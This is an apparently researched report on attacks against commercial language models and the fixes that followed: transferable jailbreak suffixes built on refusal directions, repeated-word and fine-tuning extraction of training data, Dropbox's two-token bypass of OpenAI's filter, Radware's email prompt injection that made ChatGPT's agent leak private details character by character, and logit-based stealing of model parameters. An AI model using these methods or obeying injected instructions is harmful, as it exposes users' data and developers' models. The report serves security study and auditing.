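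Plain GCG did much worse in the same comparison, reaching 20% on GPT-3.5 and only 2% on GPT-4o. The 76% came from adding a new objective, called IRIS, to a different search method that starts from a handwritten jailbreak. That method reached 56% on GPT-4o without IRIS. When Huang and colleagues added IRIS to GCG, which needs no handwritten jailbreak, they got 22% on GPT-4o and 86% on GPT-3.5.

The attack was also weaker on requests that the researchers had not used to build or choose the suffixes. On a second benchmark of 200 such requests, the success rate for GPT-4o fell to 56%. Some of the prompts sent to o1 never reached the model because a filter in the API, probably one that screens prompts, rejected them. Still, a suffix made on a small open model worked on more than half of the requests to a much stronger closed one, almost two years after OpenAI learned about the technique.

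### Why suffixes transfer

Huang and colleagues developed IRIS from a guess about why some suffixes work on so many requests. They had noticed that a suffix built for one request often did better on others. On Llama 2, suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were built for, yet the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all the requests. This suggests that a good suffix switches off refusal in general rather than drawing out one particular answer.

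Earlier research had found a way to measure refusal inside a model. As a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers average these over many harmful prompts, then subtract the average for harmless prompts to get the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

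IRIS searches for suffixes that keep the model's activations away from the refusal direction, as well as making compliance likely. On Llama 3, the open model used for the search, this raised the success rate from 2% with plain GCG to 58%. The suffixes also became better at attacking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which is indirect evidence that these closed models represent refusal in a similar way. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this directly, because doing so requires access to the models' activations.

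Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, including Kolter, who worked on the 2023 paper, studied the same idea statistically in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). They used GCG to build 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open-weight models. Then they looked for properties that predicted whether a suffix would work on a request it was not built for.

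Among the suffix's own properties, the best predictor of transfer was its push, which is how far it moves the model's activations away from the refusal direction. Suffixes also transferred more easily to requests that triggered less refusal to begin with. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation. This fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that a suffix can work on requests it wasn't built for.

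Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues had so much success with Llama 3, although Meade and colleagues had little success when they built suffixes on well-defended models with plain GCG.

Both studies fit the broader account in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, that jailbreaks transfer between models that encode text alike, since a shared refusal direction would be one case of this. But Ball and colleagues tested four models, none of them closed, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Their statistics can't show how much of the transfer to ChatGPT in 2023 came from a shared refusal direction and how much came from Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers.

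### The string, the method and the weakness

The claim that particular strings worked now depends on the researchers' own records. It is still believable, because they had screenshots, the companies did not dispute the result, and OpenAI thanked them. But the exact success rate on GPT-4 is lost unless someone kept the model's answers, and a published suffix that fails today may still have worked in July 2023.

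The claim about the method is easier to check, because anyone can still download the open models, the code and the 388 requests. Meade and colleagues closely matched the original results on Vicuna and the transfer to GPT-3.5, but not the transfer to GPT-4. The method also has limits unrelated to patches. Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and got harmful answers to only 4% of standard harmful requests and 12% of requests for harmful code. They used a smaller search than the 2023 paper, so a determined attacker would probably do better, but they had the weights and no hidden filter to get past.

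The best-supported claim is that closed models share a class of weakness with open ones. Using new suffixes and a different search method, Huang and colleagues found this weakness in models that OpenAI released after the 2023 disclosure, so blocking the old suffixes could not have removed it. Their result doesn't show that the weakness is equally severe in every model, and in all three studies success rates were much lower on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

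The models behind the newer evidence are also being retired. OpenAI scheduled o3-mini and the first GPT-4o snapshot to shut down on 23 October 2026. The two remaining GPT-4o snapshots are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so anyone who wants to check the 76% figure on one of those has about six weeks left.

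## The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, 2023–2024

Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, who helped develop the 2023 suffixes, also worked on training-data extraction that summer. On 28 November 2023 they and eight colleagues reported that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, eventually stopped repeating it and sometimes wrote out passages from its training data. OpenAI had known about the attack for 90 days. A reporter who tried the request after publication got a refusal, and OpenAI did not announce what it had changed.

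### Counting memorised text in open models

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) began *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* with nine open-weight models from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama-INCITE families, whose developers had published their training data. The researchers prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output and searched that model's training data for matches.

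The researchers counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, appeared word for word in the training data. To set this threshold, they measured how much text newly published news articles share by chance. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. They also excluded repetitive strings such as lists of numbers.

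Searching terabytes of text for each passage would take too long, so the researchers built a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it. A program can then look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

Depending on the model, between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output tokens belonged to a memorised passage. Nasr and colleagues recovered between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from each model. An earlier study of GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 examples, by searching the web by hand. They prompted their models in much the same way as that study, so most of the increase came from better checking.

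To test models whose training data is secret, the researchers merged four large public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte comparison set. A 50-token match with this set is strong evidence of memorisation, because a chance match of that length is very unlikely. Output that doesn't match may still be memorised, because the set is incomplete. When the researchers searched Google for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found text from 150 of them on the web, but the comparison set had matched only 70. The figures for closed models are therefore probably too low.

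### Making ChatGPT diverge

ChatGPT produced almost no memorised text when prompted with the Wikipedia snippets. Of 50 million tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind it, only 0.02% belonged to a memorised passage. The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting, was 0.85%. Either ChatGPT had memorised much less, or its training as a chat assistant was hiding what it had memorised.

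When asked to repeat a word, ChatGPT would typically do so several hundred times and then diverge, abandoning the task and writing something unrelated. Most of this text was nonsense, but some of it matched the comparison set exactly. For about $200 in API fees, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different memorised examples, including code, poems and people's contact details. The longest was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Of the outputs the researchers checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

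Under the repeated-word attack, roughly 3% of the tokens ChatGPT emitted were memorised text, about 150 times the rate that the Wikipedia snippets had produced. That multiple depends heavily on the very low baseline rate. In a smaller test for a later version of the paper, the same researchers measured a rate of 0.08% for ordinary GPT-3.5, which would make the increase about 35-fold. The number of extracted examples doesn't depend on the baseline.

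Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly why ChatGPT diverged. In tests on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the probability of repeating a one-token word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% soon after 250 repeats, but for words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% even after several thousand. During training, developers join documents with a special marker between them, and the model learns to start afresh after it. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token has a similar effect. They found some support for this by examining the internals of LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model, but could not do the same with ChatGPT.

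The open models helped to validate the measurement, but they don't reproduce the attack. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried it on 12 open models in the conference version of their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. All of them diverged, but even the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA produced memorised text in less than 0.14% of cases. Anyone can still see glitch tokens fail in GPT-J or build a suffix on Vicuna, but no comparable model can be downloaded to repeat the ChatGPT result.

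### A fix without an announcement

Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper, according to the team's post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. On 31 July the team found that some of ChatGPT's output matched a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published 90 days later, following the custom for software flaws. In the paper, they thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the problem but don't describe or date the fix. CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI had made no public statement, so outsiders had to infer the fix from failed attempts to repeat the attack.

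The results of those attempts varied by model and service. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT denied the request. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes three other tests. GPT-4 blocked the attack, and GPT-3.5, reached through OpenAI's API, repeated the word endlessly without leaking anything. GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud still broke off into random text, though the reporter could not tell whether it was training data. Microsoft's copy may not yet have received OpenAI's fix, but one reporter's quick test is weak evidence for that.

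The best-dated record comes from Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products and had been studying repeated text in prompts since April 2023. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) show that on 26 October 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI received the draft, a prompt containing thousands of copies of one word still disrupted GPT-3.5's responses. By 4 January 2024, the API refused such prompts. They write in one place that the filter was added after the paper was published, and in another that it was already there by publication. OpenAI could resolve this inconsistency by disclosing when it added the filter.

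A filter for repeated tokens in the prompt also can't explain everything outsiders saw, because a short request to repeat a word forever may contain the word only once. OpenAI had probably made some other change that stopped these requests, perhaps by training the model to refuse them or by checking its output.

The attack no longer works, but the researchers' paper prints the 100 longest passages they extracted, and anyone can still check these against the web. 404 Media checked some of the published outputs and found the same text online. Readers have to take the researchers' word that ChatGPT produced the passages, though there is some outside support. In early August 2023, other people had independently come across the same behaviour, without realising that they were looking at training data.

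### The warning about terms of service

In early December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT was flagging these requests as a breach of its rules, and described the technique as banned. But when Neowin tested a similar request for *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation*, ChatGPT warned only that it "may violate our content policy or terms of service".

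Neowin then read the terms and found no rule against asking for a repeated word. The terms prohibited only "automated or programmatic" extraction of data, which might describe a program sending thousands of queries, but hardly a person typing one request. Business Insider asked for a different word and received an ordinary refusal instead of the warning, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*.

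These reports are good evidence that OpenAI had added an automated warning, but not that it had changed its terms. A developer can attach a stock warning to any filter, including one that flags requests the written rules allow. A change in the terms would have applied to every user, including those whose requests the filter missed, and could have given OpenAI grounds to close a tester's account. A researcher who wanted to check the fix could not tell from the message alone whether doing so was allowed.

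### How Dropbox got past the filter

The filter that Dropbox encountered in January 2024 looked for a single token repeated many times. Breitenbach and Wood found that repeating a string of two tokens still worked. On 8 January, one such string made GPT-3.5 write several sentences from a programming tool's documentation. The next day, another made GPT-4 write a passage from the Book of Genesis nearly word for word.

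These examples are weaker than the original ones. The longest match Breitenbach and Wood list within a single documentation sentence is 43 tokens, fewer than the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required. The Genesis passage did not appear every time, and a model could learn Bible verses from many web pages. But the documentation sentences together contain more than 100 matching tokens from one page, which is very unlikely to be chance. OpenAI also confirmed that both findings were training-data extraction vulnerabilities.

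The 2023 paper had reported that asking ChatGPT to repeat words of more than one token *never* made it diverge. Dropbox's result doesn't directly contradict this, because its prompts contained thousands of copies of the string, whereas the paper described requests to repeat a word. Still, "never" was too strong as a guide for anyone designing a defence. Breitenbach and Wood note that OpenAI's filter reflected the paper's emphasis on single tokens, so it missed repeated multi-token strings.

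Dropbox reported the problem on 24 January, and OpenAI asked for up to 90 days to confirm and fix it. By 29 January the API was blocking the two-token strings as well. OpenAI then let Dropbox publish early, on 19 March. After Dropbox reported that some requests to repeat a phrase ran for more than ten minutes, OpenAI added a time limit but did not confirm a bug. Outsiders know when Dropbox reported the flaw, and can date the start of the block to within five days, only because Dropbox kept testing and published dated screenshots.

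### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

Nasr and colleagues had warned in their post that a fix like OpenAI's first one would not be enough. They distinguished a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, which is a particular attack on it. For example, a website may be vulnerable because it inserts whatever users type into its database commands. A firewall can block requests containing one known malicious command, but attackers can write another.

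The exploit against ChatGPT was the request to repeat a word. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised much of its training data and could diverge from its chat behaviour. The team wrote that a developer could easily stop the exploit by adding a filter or training the model to refuse. That would leave the vulnerabilities open to other exploits, including ones that looked nothing like the first.

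Dropbox's attack supports only part of this prediction, because it closely resembled the original. A test in the 2023 paper gives better evidence that the memorised text could still be extracted. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them correctly. The related gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%, although the passages hadn't been extracted from that model. So the memorised text probably came from an early stage of training that the two models shared, and ChatGPT's later training mostly hid it.

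A full fix is less clear. Models memorise repeated text more often, but removing duplicates from the training data hardly changed how much the researchers could extract from the larger Pythia model. The paper attributes this to coarse methods of finding duplicates. Retraining a large model is also slow and expensive, while OpenAI extended its filter within days. A developer that has already released a model may have little choice but to patch exploits as people find them. These patches are worth having, since the original attack needed only one simple request and $200, but they don't justify claiming that the model no longer contains the memorised text.

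### The fine-tuning attack

The 2025 conference version adds an attack very different from the first. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models by training them further on the customers' own examples. Nasr and colleagues used this service to teach the models to continue a piece of text instead of answering as an assistant. They used 1,000 examples, either from The Pile, a public dataset, or from text they had extracted with the repeated-word attack. Then they prompted the models with Wikipedia snippets again and counted memorised passages that were not in the fine-tuning examples.

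The table gives the percentage of output tokens that belonged to a memorised passage.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on public documents | After fine-tuning on extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 4.27 | 16.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 11.35 |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.44 |

Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, and it let the researchers target particular texts. When they gave a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the beginning of a passage from a published book, it continued with at least 50 correct tokens for about 4% of the passages. They did not know which books OpenAI had used in training, so the rate for books in the training data may be higher.

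The Llama result is the easiest to check, because Meta also published the version of Llama 2 without chat training. That version emitted memorised text at a rate of 4.11%. Chat training reduced the measured rate to zero, and fine-tuning then raised it to about a third of the original. This is direct evidence that chat training can hide memorised text without removing it. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because OpenAI has not released the versions without chat training.

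The fine-tuning attack is the strongest support for the distinction between exploits and vulnerabilities, because a filter for repeated words doesn't affect it. Nasr and colleagues reported that OpenAI had patched their first attack, but they thought the second would be harder to stop without major changes to the fine-tuning service. OpenAI had also supported this research with free credits and limited access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. The results apply to the versions available in late 2023 and early 2024, and the paper, published in 2025, doesn't establish whether the attack still worked by then.

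The later paper also revises the claim that the first attack was specific to ChatGPT. When the team tried it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released after the 2023 paper, the model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. The researchers identified text from 23 training documents, at a cost of $113. They report that the attack did not work on GPT-4, but Dropbox had succeeded there with two-token strings, so failure with one kind of prompt was again a poor guide to whether another would work.

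Other researchers have since developed the idea. *Retracing the Past* (2025) proposes fine-tuning chat models on questions paired with wrong answers, to make them more likely to output memorised text when a prompt leaves them uncertain what comes next. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found in tests on commercial models in 2025 that attackers do not always need fine-tuning to extract memorised text.

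### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI has also had to fix variants of an attack on data that users connect to ChatGPT, such as their email. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that hides instructions in an email. When a user asked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to go through their inbox, the instructions made it add private details to a web address and open it, which sent the details to the attacker. Radware reported this on 18 June 2025. It dates the fix to early August and notes "No communication to us"; OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, but Radware got round this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit, so that ChatGPT could leak the details one character at a time. Radware reported the variant on 26 September,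 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. As with the repeated words, the first fix blocked one way of carrying out the attack, but ChatGPT could still follow instructions hidden in an email.

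## Recovering model parameters through the API, 2024

In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and twelve colleagues showed that customers could work out some of the secret parameters of OpenAI's models from the numbers its API returned. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting their interfaces. Customers noticed OpenAI's restriction almost at once because it broke some of their programs. The restriction also made it much more expensive for outsiders to use the same numbers to check whether a model had changed.

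### How the scores reveal a model's width

A language model's earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden vector. The model then multiplies this vector by its final matrix, which has *h* columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores called logits, one per token, which the model converts into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. The open-weight LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

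The logits therefore can't vary freely. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and hidden vectors of two numbers, *a* and *b*, which its final matrix turns into the logits *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2, −5) |

Someone who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is twice the first minus the second. Any further list will also be a combination of the first two. The rank of a stack of lists is the smallest number of them that can be combined to produce all the rest. Here the rank is 2, which is the size of the hidden vector.

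Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) state this as a lemma in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. If *W* is the final matrix and the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors for many prompts, the logits for those prompts form the matrix *Q* = *WH*. The rank of *Q* can't exceed *h*, because *W* has only *h* columns. It equals *h* if *W* and *H* both have rank *h*, which is very likely once the attacker has sent more than *h* varied prompts.

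Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of others. The researchers therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The first *h* values are large and the rest are close to zero, so *h* is the number of values before the sharpest drop.

The lists also reveal the final matrix, but only in scrambled form. In the toy example, the first two lists, placed side by side, equal the true matrix multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. Nobody can undo the scrambling from the outputs alone, because a model with the scrambled matrix and earlier layers that compensated for it would give identical outputs. When the researchers say they extracted the full matrix, they mean this scrambled version.

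### Reading the scores through the API

No commercial API known to the researchers returned complete logits. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 added to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a word. The cheapest form of the attack needs both features.

A log probability is a token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the gap between two log probabilities equals the gap between the two logits. Suppose the toy model's API returns only the top two tokens. For prompt 1, the third token has the highest logit, 3, and the fourth has the lowest, 0. An attacker adds a bias of 10 to the fourth token, which brings it to the top. The API now returns the fourth and third tokens, and the fourth's log probability is 7 higher. Subtracting the bias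 of 10 from that gap gives −3, so the fourth token's true logit is 3 below the third's.

With five log probabilities per query, an attacker can keep one token as a reference and learn the logits of four others. Collecting all the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries. To find only *h*, the attacker can collect the logits of slightly more than *h* tokens for each prompt.

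### Checks on open models and results on closed ones

The researchers first tried the attack on six open-weight models of known size. For five, the result was exact or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768. They inspected the model and found that its hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions at its default precision. The other 11 appeared at higher precision but were very weak. If the attack had given an unexpected result for a closed model, only the developer could have explained it.

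The recovered matrices were close to the true ones. After the two were aligned as closely as possible, the typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a matrix of random starting weights.

OpenAI gave permission in advance for tests on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
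| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers therefore recovered the full matrices of ada and babbage for under $20 in total. Ada's matrix contains about 51 million numbers, if it uses the same vocabulary as the other GPT-3 models.

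The GPT-3.5 result is narrower than parts of the paper suggest. According to one passage, the attacks on the size and on the matrix both worked on all five models. But according to the notes to the results, the team did not extract the matrix from the last three, to keep the weights secure. The estimated cost of under $2,000 in the paper's summary is for the instruct version. The estimate for the chat version is four times as high.

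### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were exactly right. The researchers also report that their matrices for ada and babbage matched the real weights with a typical error of no more than about 0.0007, a comparison that required OpenAI's copy of the weights. They published the sizes of the three older models OpenAI had deprecated. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the two GPT-3.5 sizes, and they deleted all the data from the attack.

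OpenAI's confirmation is stronger evidence than any later re-test could be. OpenAI compared the researchers' answer with the true value for the version they had attacked, so the comparison stays valid even if the API changes. If a re-test fails today, it can't show whether the original result was wrong or the system has changed. OpenAI also had little reason to endorse a false claim that its secrets had leaked.

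The confirmation has limits, since the public knows of it through the paper, and one of the paper's 14 authors, Eric Wallace, worked at OpenAI. For GPT-3.5, readers know only that an unpublished number was correct. The researchers later found that logits can show which of two common methods a model uses to rescale its hidden vectors. This worked on ada and babbage, but they couldn't try it on GPT-3.5 because the data had been deleted.

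A second team independently discovered the same property and published in the same month, but without confirmation of its result. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 lists of logits from a January 2024 snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The team guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty responses can only raise the estimate.

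The point about faulty responses is sound, but the one about powers of two is weak, because some models have hidden sizes that aren't powers of two. OpenAI's own babbage-002 uses 1,536, and two of the LLaMA models use 5,120 and 6,656. The data support only an upper limit of about 4,650, and OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the hidden size.

### What OpenAI and Google stopped offering

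The Carlini team had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they built a proof of concept in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and several that were not, in case a variant worked there. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, after which the team published.

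Both companies limited customers' ability to use logit bias and log probabilities in the same query. The post gives no further detail about Google's change. Carlini and colleagues write that after OpenAI's change, logit bias no longer affected the log probabilities that the API returned.

Customers worked this out themselves. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user dated the change to 3 March and noted that the bias still influenced which tokens the model chose. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported that the API now returned up to 20 log probabilities instead of five. One participant guessed the reason correctly but linked to the repeated-word attack, and another pointed out that the dates didn't fit.

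So OpenAI gave customers more log probabilities but no longer let them control which tokens these covered. In the toy example, the API would keep returning the top two tokens whatever the bias, so an attacker would never see the fourth token's log probability.

The attack is still possible, because an attacker can learn logits from the model's choice of token. At temperature zero, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit after the bias is added. An attacker can try different biases on a token until it only just becomes the output, and the bias needed equals the gap between its logit and the top one. The team's best version of this takes 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, or about 15 times as many. They estimate that having both features makes the attack about ten times cheaper overall. By that estimate, recovering the matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about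 $20,000 instead of $2,000, which a competitor could easily afford.

Even so, this was a better fix than OpenAI's filter for repeated words, which Dropbox soon got past. The parameter attack depends on two features of the API, not on the wording of a prompt, so an attacker can't bring the cost back down to its old level by rephrasing. But the fix also took functionality away from honest customers. The user in the first forum thread had been using logit bias to read the probabilities of particular tokens, and asked for a workaround.

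Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models. OpenAI still offers it on some models.

### The same property as an auditing tool

Finlayson and colleagues argue that developers should treat the leak as a feature. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, so an output that breaks this rule must have come from a different final matrix. They call the set of all outputs a model can produce its image. Two models are very unlikely to have the same image, so it can serve as a signature. They tested this with one output from a version of the small open-weight model Pythia-70M saved at training step 120,000. The output fitted that version's image, but not the images of the versions saved just before and after it.

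An auditor who recorded a closed model's image could also learn what kind of update its developer had made.

| Logits for a fixed prompt | Image | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | None |
| Different | Same | A new system prompt, or retraining that left the final matrix alone |
| Different | Changed in only a few directions | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning |
| Different | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

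This would help outsiders distinguish silent patches that look alike in the model's output text. The LoRA row is still a proposal because the team left the detection method to future work.

An auditor needs the same complete logits as an attacker, so restricting the API raises the price for both. For a model like GPT-3.5, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recording the image would cost $512 with log probabilities and $16,384 with an older method that doesn't use them. The increase probably hurts auditors more, because an attacker who wants the hidden size or the matrix pays only once, while an auditor has to record a new image whenever the developer may have retrained the model.

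On the evidence from 2024, the restriction prevented little harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, and thought nobody could directly extend the attack to the rest of the model. They worried about attacks that might follow. OpenAI and Google could have reduced the damage to auditing by publishing the dates of model changes, or by letting selected auditors see complete logits.

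The paper also describes a defence that would have left the API's features unchanged. A developer can add fake dimensions to the final matrix and fill them with noise to make the model look wider. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. If a developer did this quietly, outside auditors could get a false measurement of the hidden size, which is another reason to value confirmation.

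### Detecting changes with less access

Outsiders can still detect many changes, because noticing that a model has changed takes much less information than identifying how. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the developer's computers process each request alongside others. The researchers therefore average repeated measurements from two periods and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce.

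The method was tested on 290 slightly altered copies of five open-weight models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 at telling altered models from originals, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Small LoRA updates were much harder to detect. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods, both of which scored lower.

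The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each a specific model on one company's API) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that companies were hosting for customers. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. So the companies have not confirmed any of the 37, although the researchers set a high threshold for counting a change.

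The monitoring team found no changes on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI itself ran, but it did detect a change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The OpenAI result fits a promise that Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI made in 2023, when some users thought the company's models were getting worse. Willison, in *The API does not just change without us telling you*, quotes Kilpatrick as saying that the models in the API were static, and notes that Kilpatrick did not mention ChatGPT. The monitoring took place in 2025, so it can't show whether the promise held in 2023.

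This method works only where an API returns log probabilities. Of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, 23% returned them. Developers can also make monitoring more expensive unintentionally. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

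*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, showed that log probabilities can also reveal the precision at which a model's logits are stored. Less precise number formats can represent only more widely spaced values. Converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same constant from each, which hides that spacing, but adding the right constant back restores it. For example, the log probabilities −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288 look arbitrary, but adding 3.1374 gives 2.1250, 0.7656 and 0.3086, which are all multiples of 1/256 to within rounding. A single constant is extremely unlikely to do this for 20 log probabilities by coincidence.

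The researchers found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format for their logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a less precise 16-bit format. An outsider could use this to detect an unannounced switch to a cheaper format, but not retraining that keeps the same format. A developer can defeat the method by adding a little random noise to the log probabilities. The method also works on few new models, because the leading developers have stopped returning log probabilities for their newest ones, partly because of what attackers can learn from them.

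Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only the model's text output (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). They look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even at temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, because of tiny variations in the arithmetic. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the answers disappears. To find such prompts, they send random single tokens as prompts, three times each, and keep those that get more than one answer.

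With five of these prompts and three samples of each, the method scored 0.9 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale and would cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.88 and would cost $67 a year. In a 23-day live test on 53 endpoints, the new method detected eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different model with 14 billion parameters. Methods of this kind rarely get such outside confirmation.

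In a larger survey, the team found near-tied prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. But they excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the figure is weak evidence about the most expensive closed models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token the model produced.

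All these methods can miss the silent patches that matter most to someone repeating an attack. A separate filter that blocks a reported jailbreak would leave the model's response to "x" unchanged. A detected change may also have nothing to do with an attack. In 2025, infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse for weeks before Anthropic identified them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

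## The New York Times's evidence against OpenAI, 2023–2026

On 27 December 2023, a month after Nasr and colleagues published the repeated-word attack, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. It attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing Times articles almost word for word. The Times tested OpenAI's closed model directly, so its case doesn't depend on whether results from an open-weight model transfer to a closed one. OpenAI replied that the Times had "hacked" its products and that ordinary users don't get such answers. The two sides have argued since then about what ordinary users get, and the court has ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations that may help settle the question.

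### What the Times showed

The New York Times (2023) alleged in its complaint that GPT-4 had "memorized" many of its articles and would output near-verbatim copies of significant portions of them when prompted. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *How did the New York Times figure out the glitch in GPT-4* (2023), the examples fill a 127-page attachment, Exhibit J, which sets GPT-4's output beside the original articles.

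The Times told the court in March 2024 that its prompts were simple and that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to draw out a memorised story, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). A language model continues the text it receives, so if it has memorised an article, it may reproduce the rest when given the opening. The repeated-word study found that chat training can suppress this, so the same prompt might work on one OpenAI product and fail on another.

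### The hacking charge

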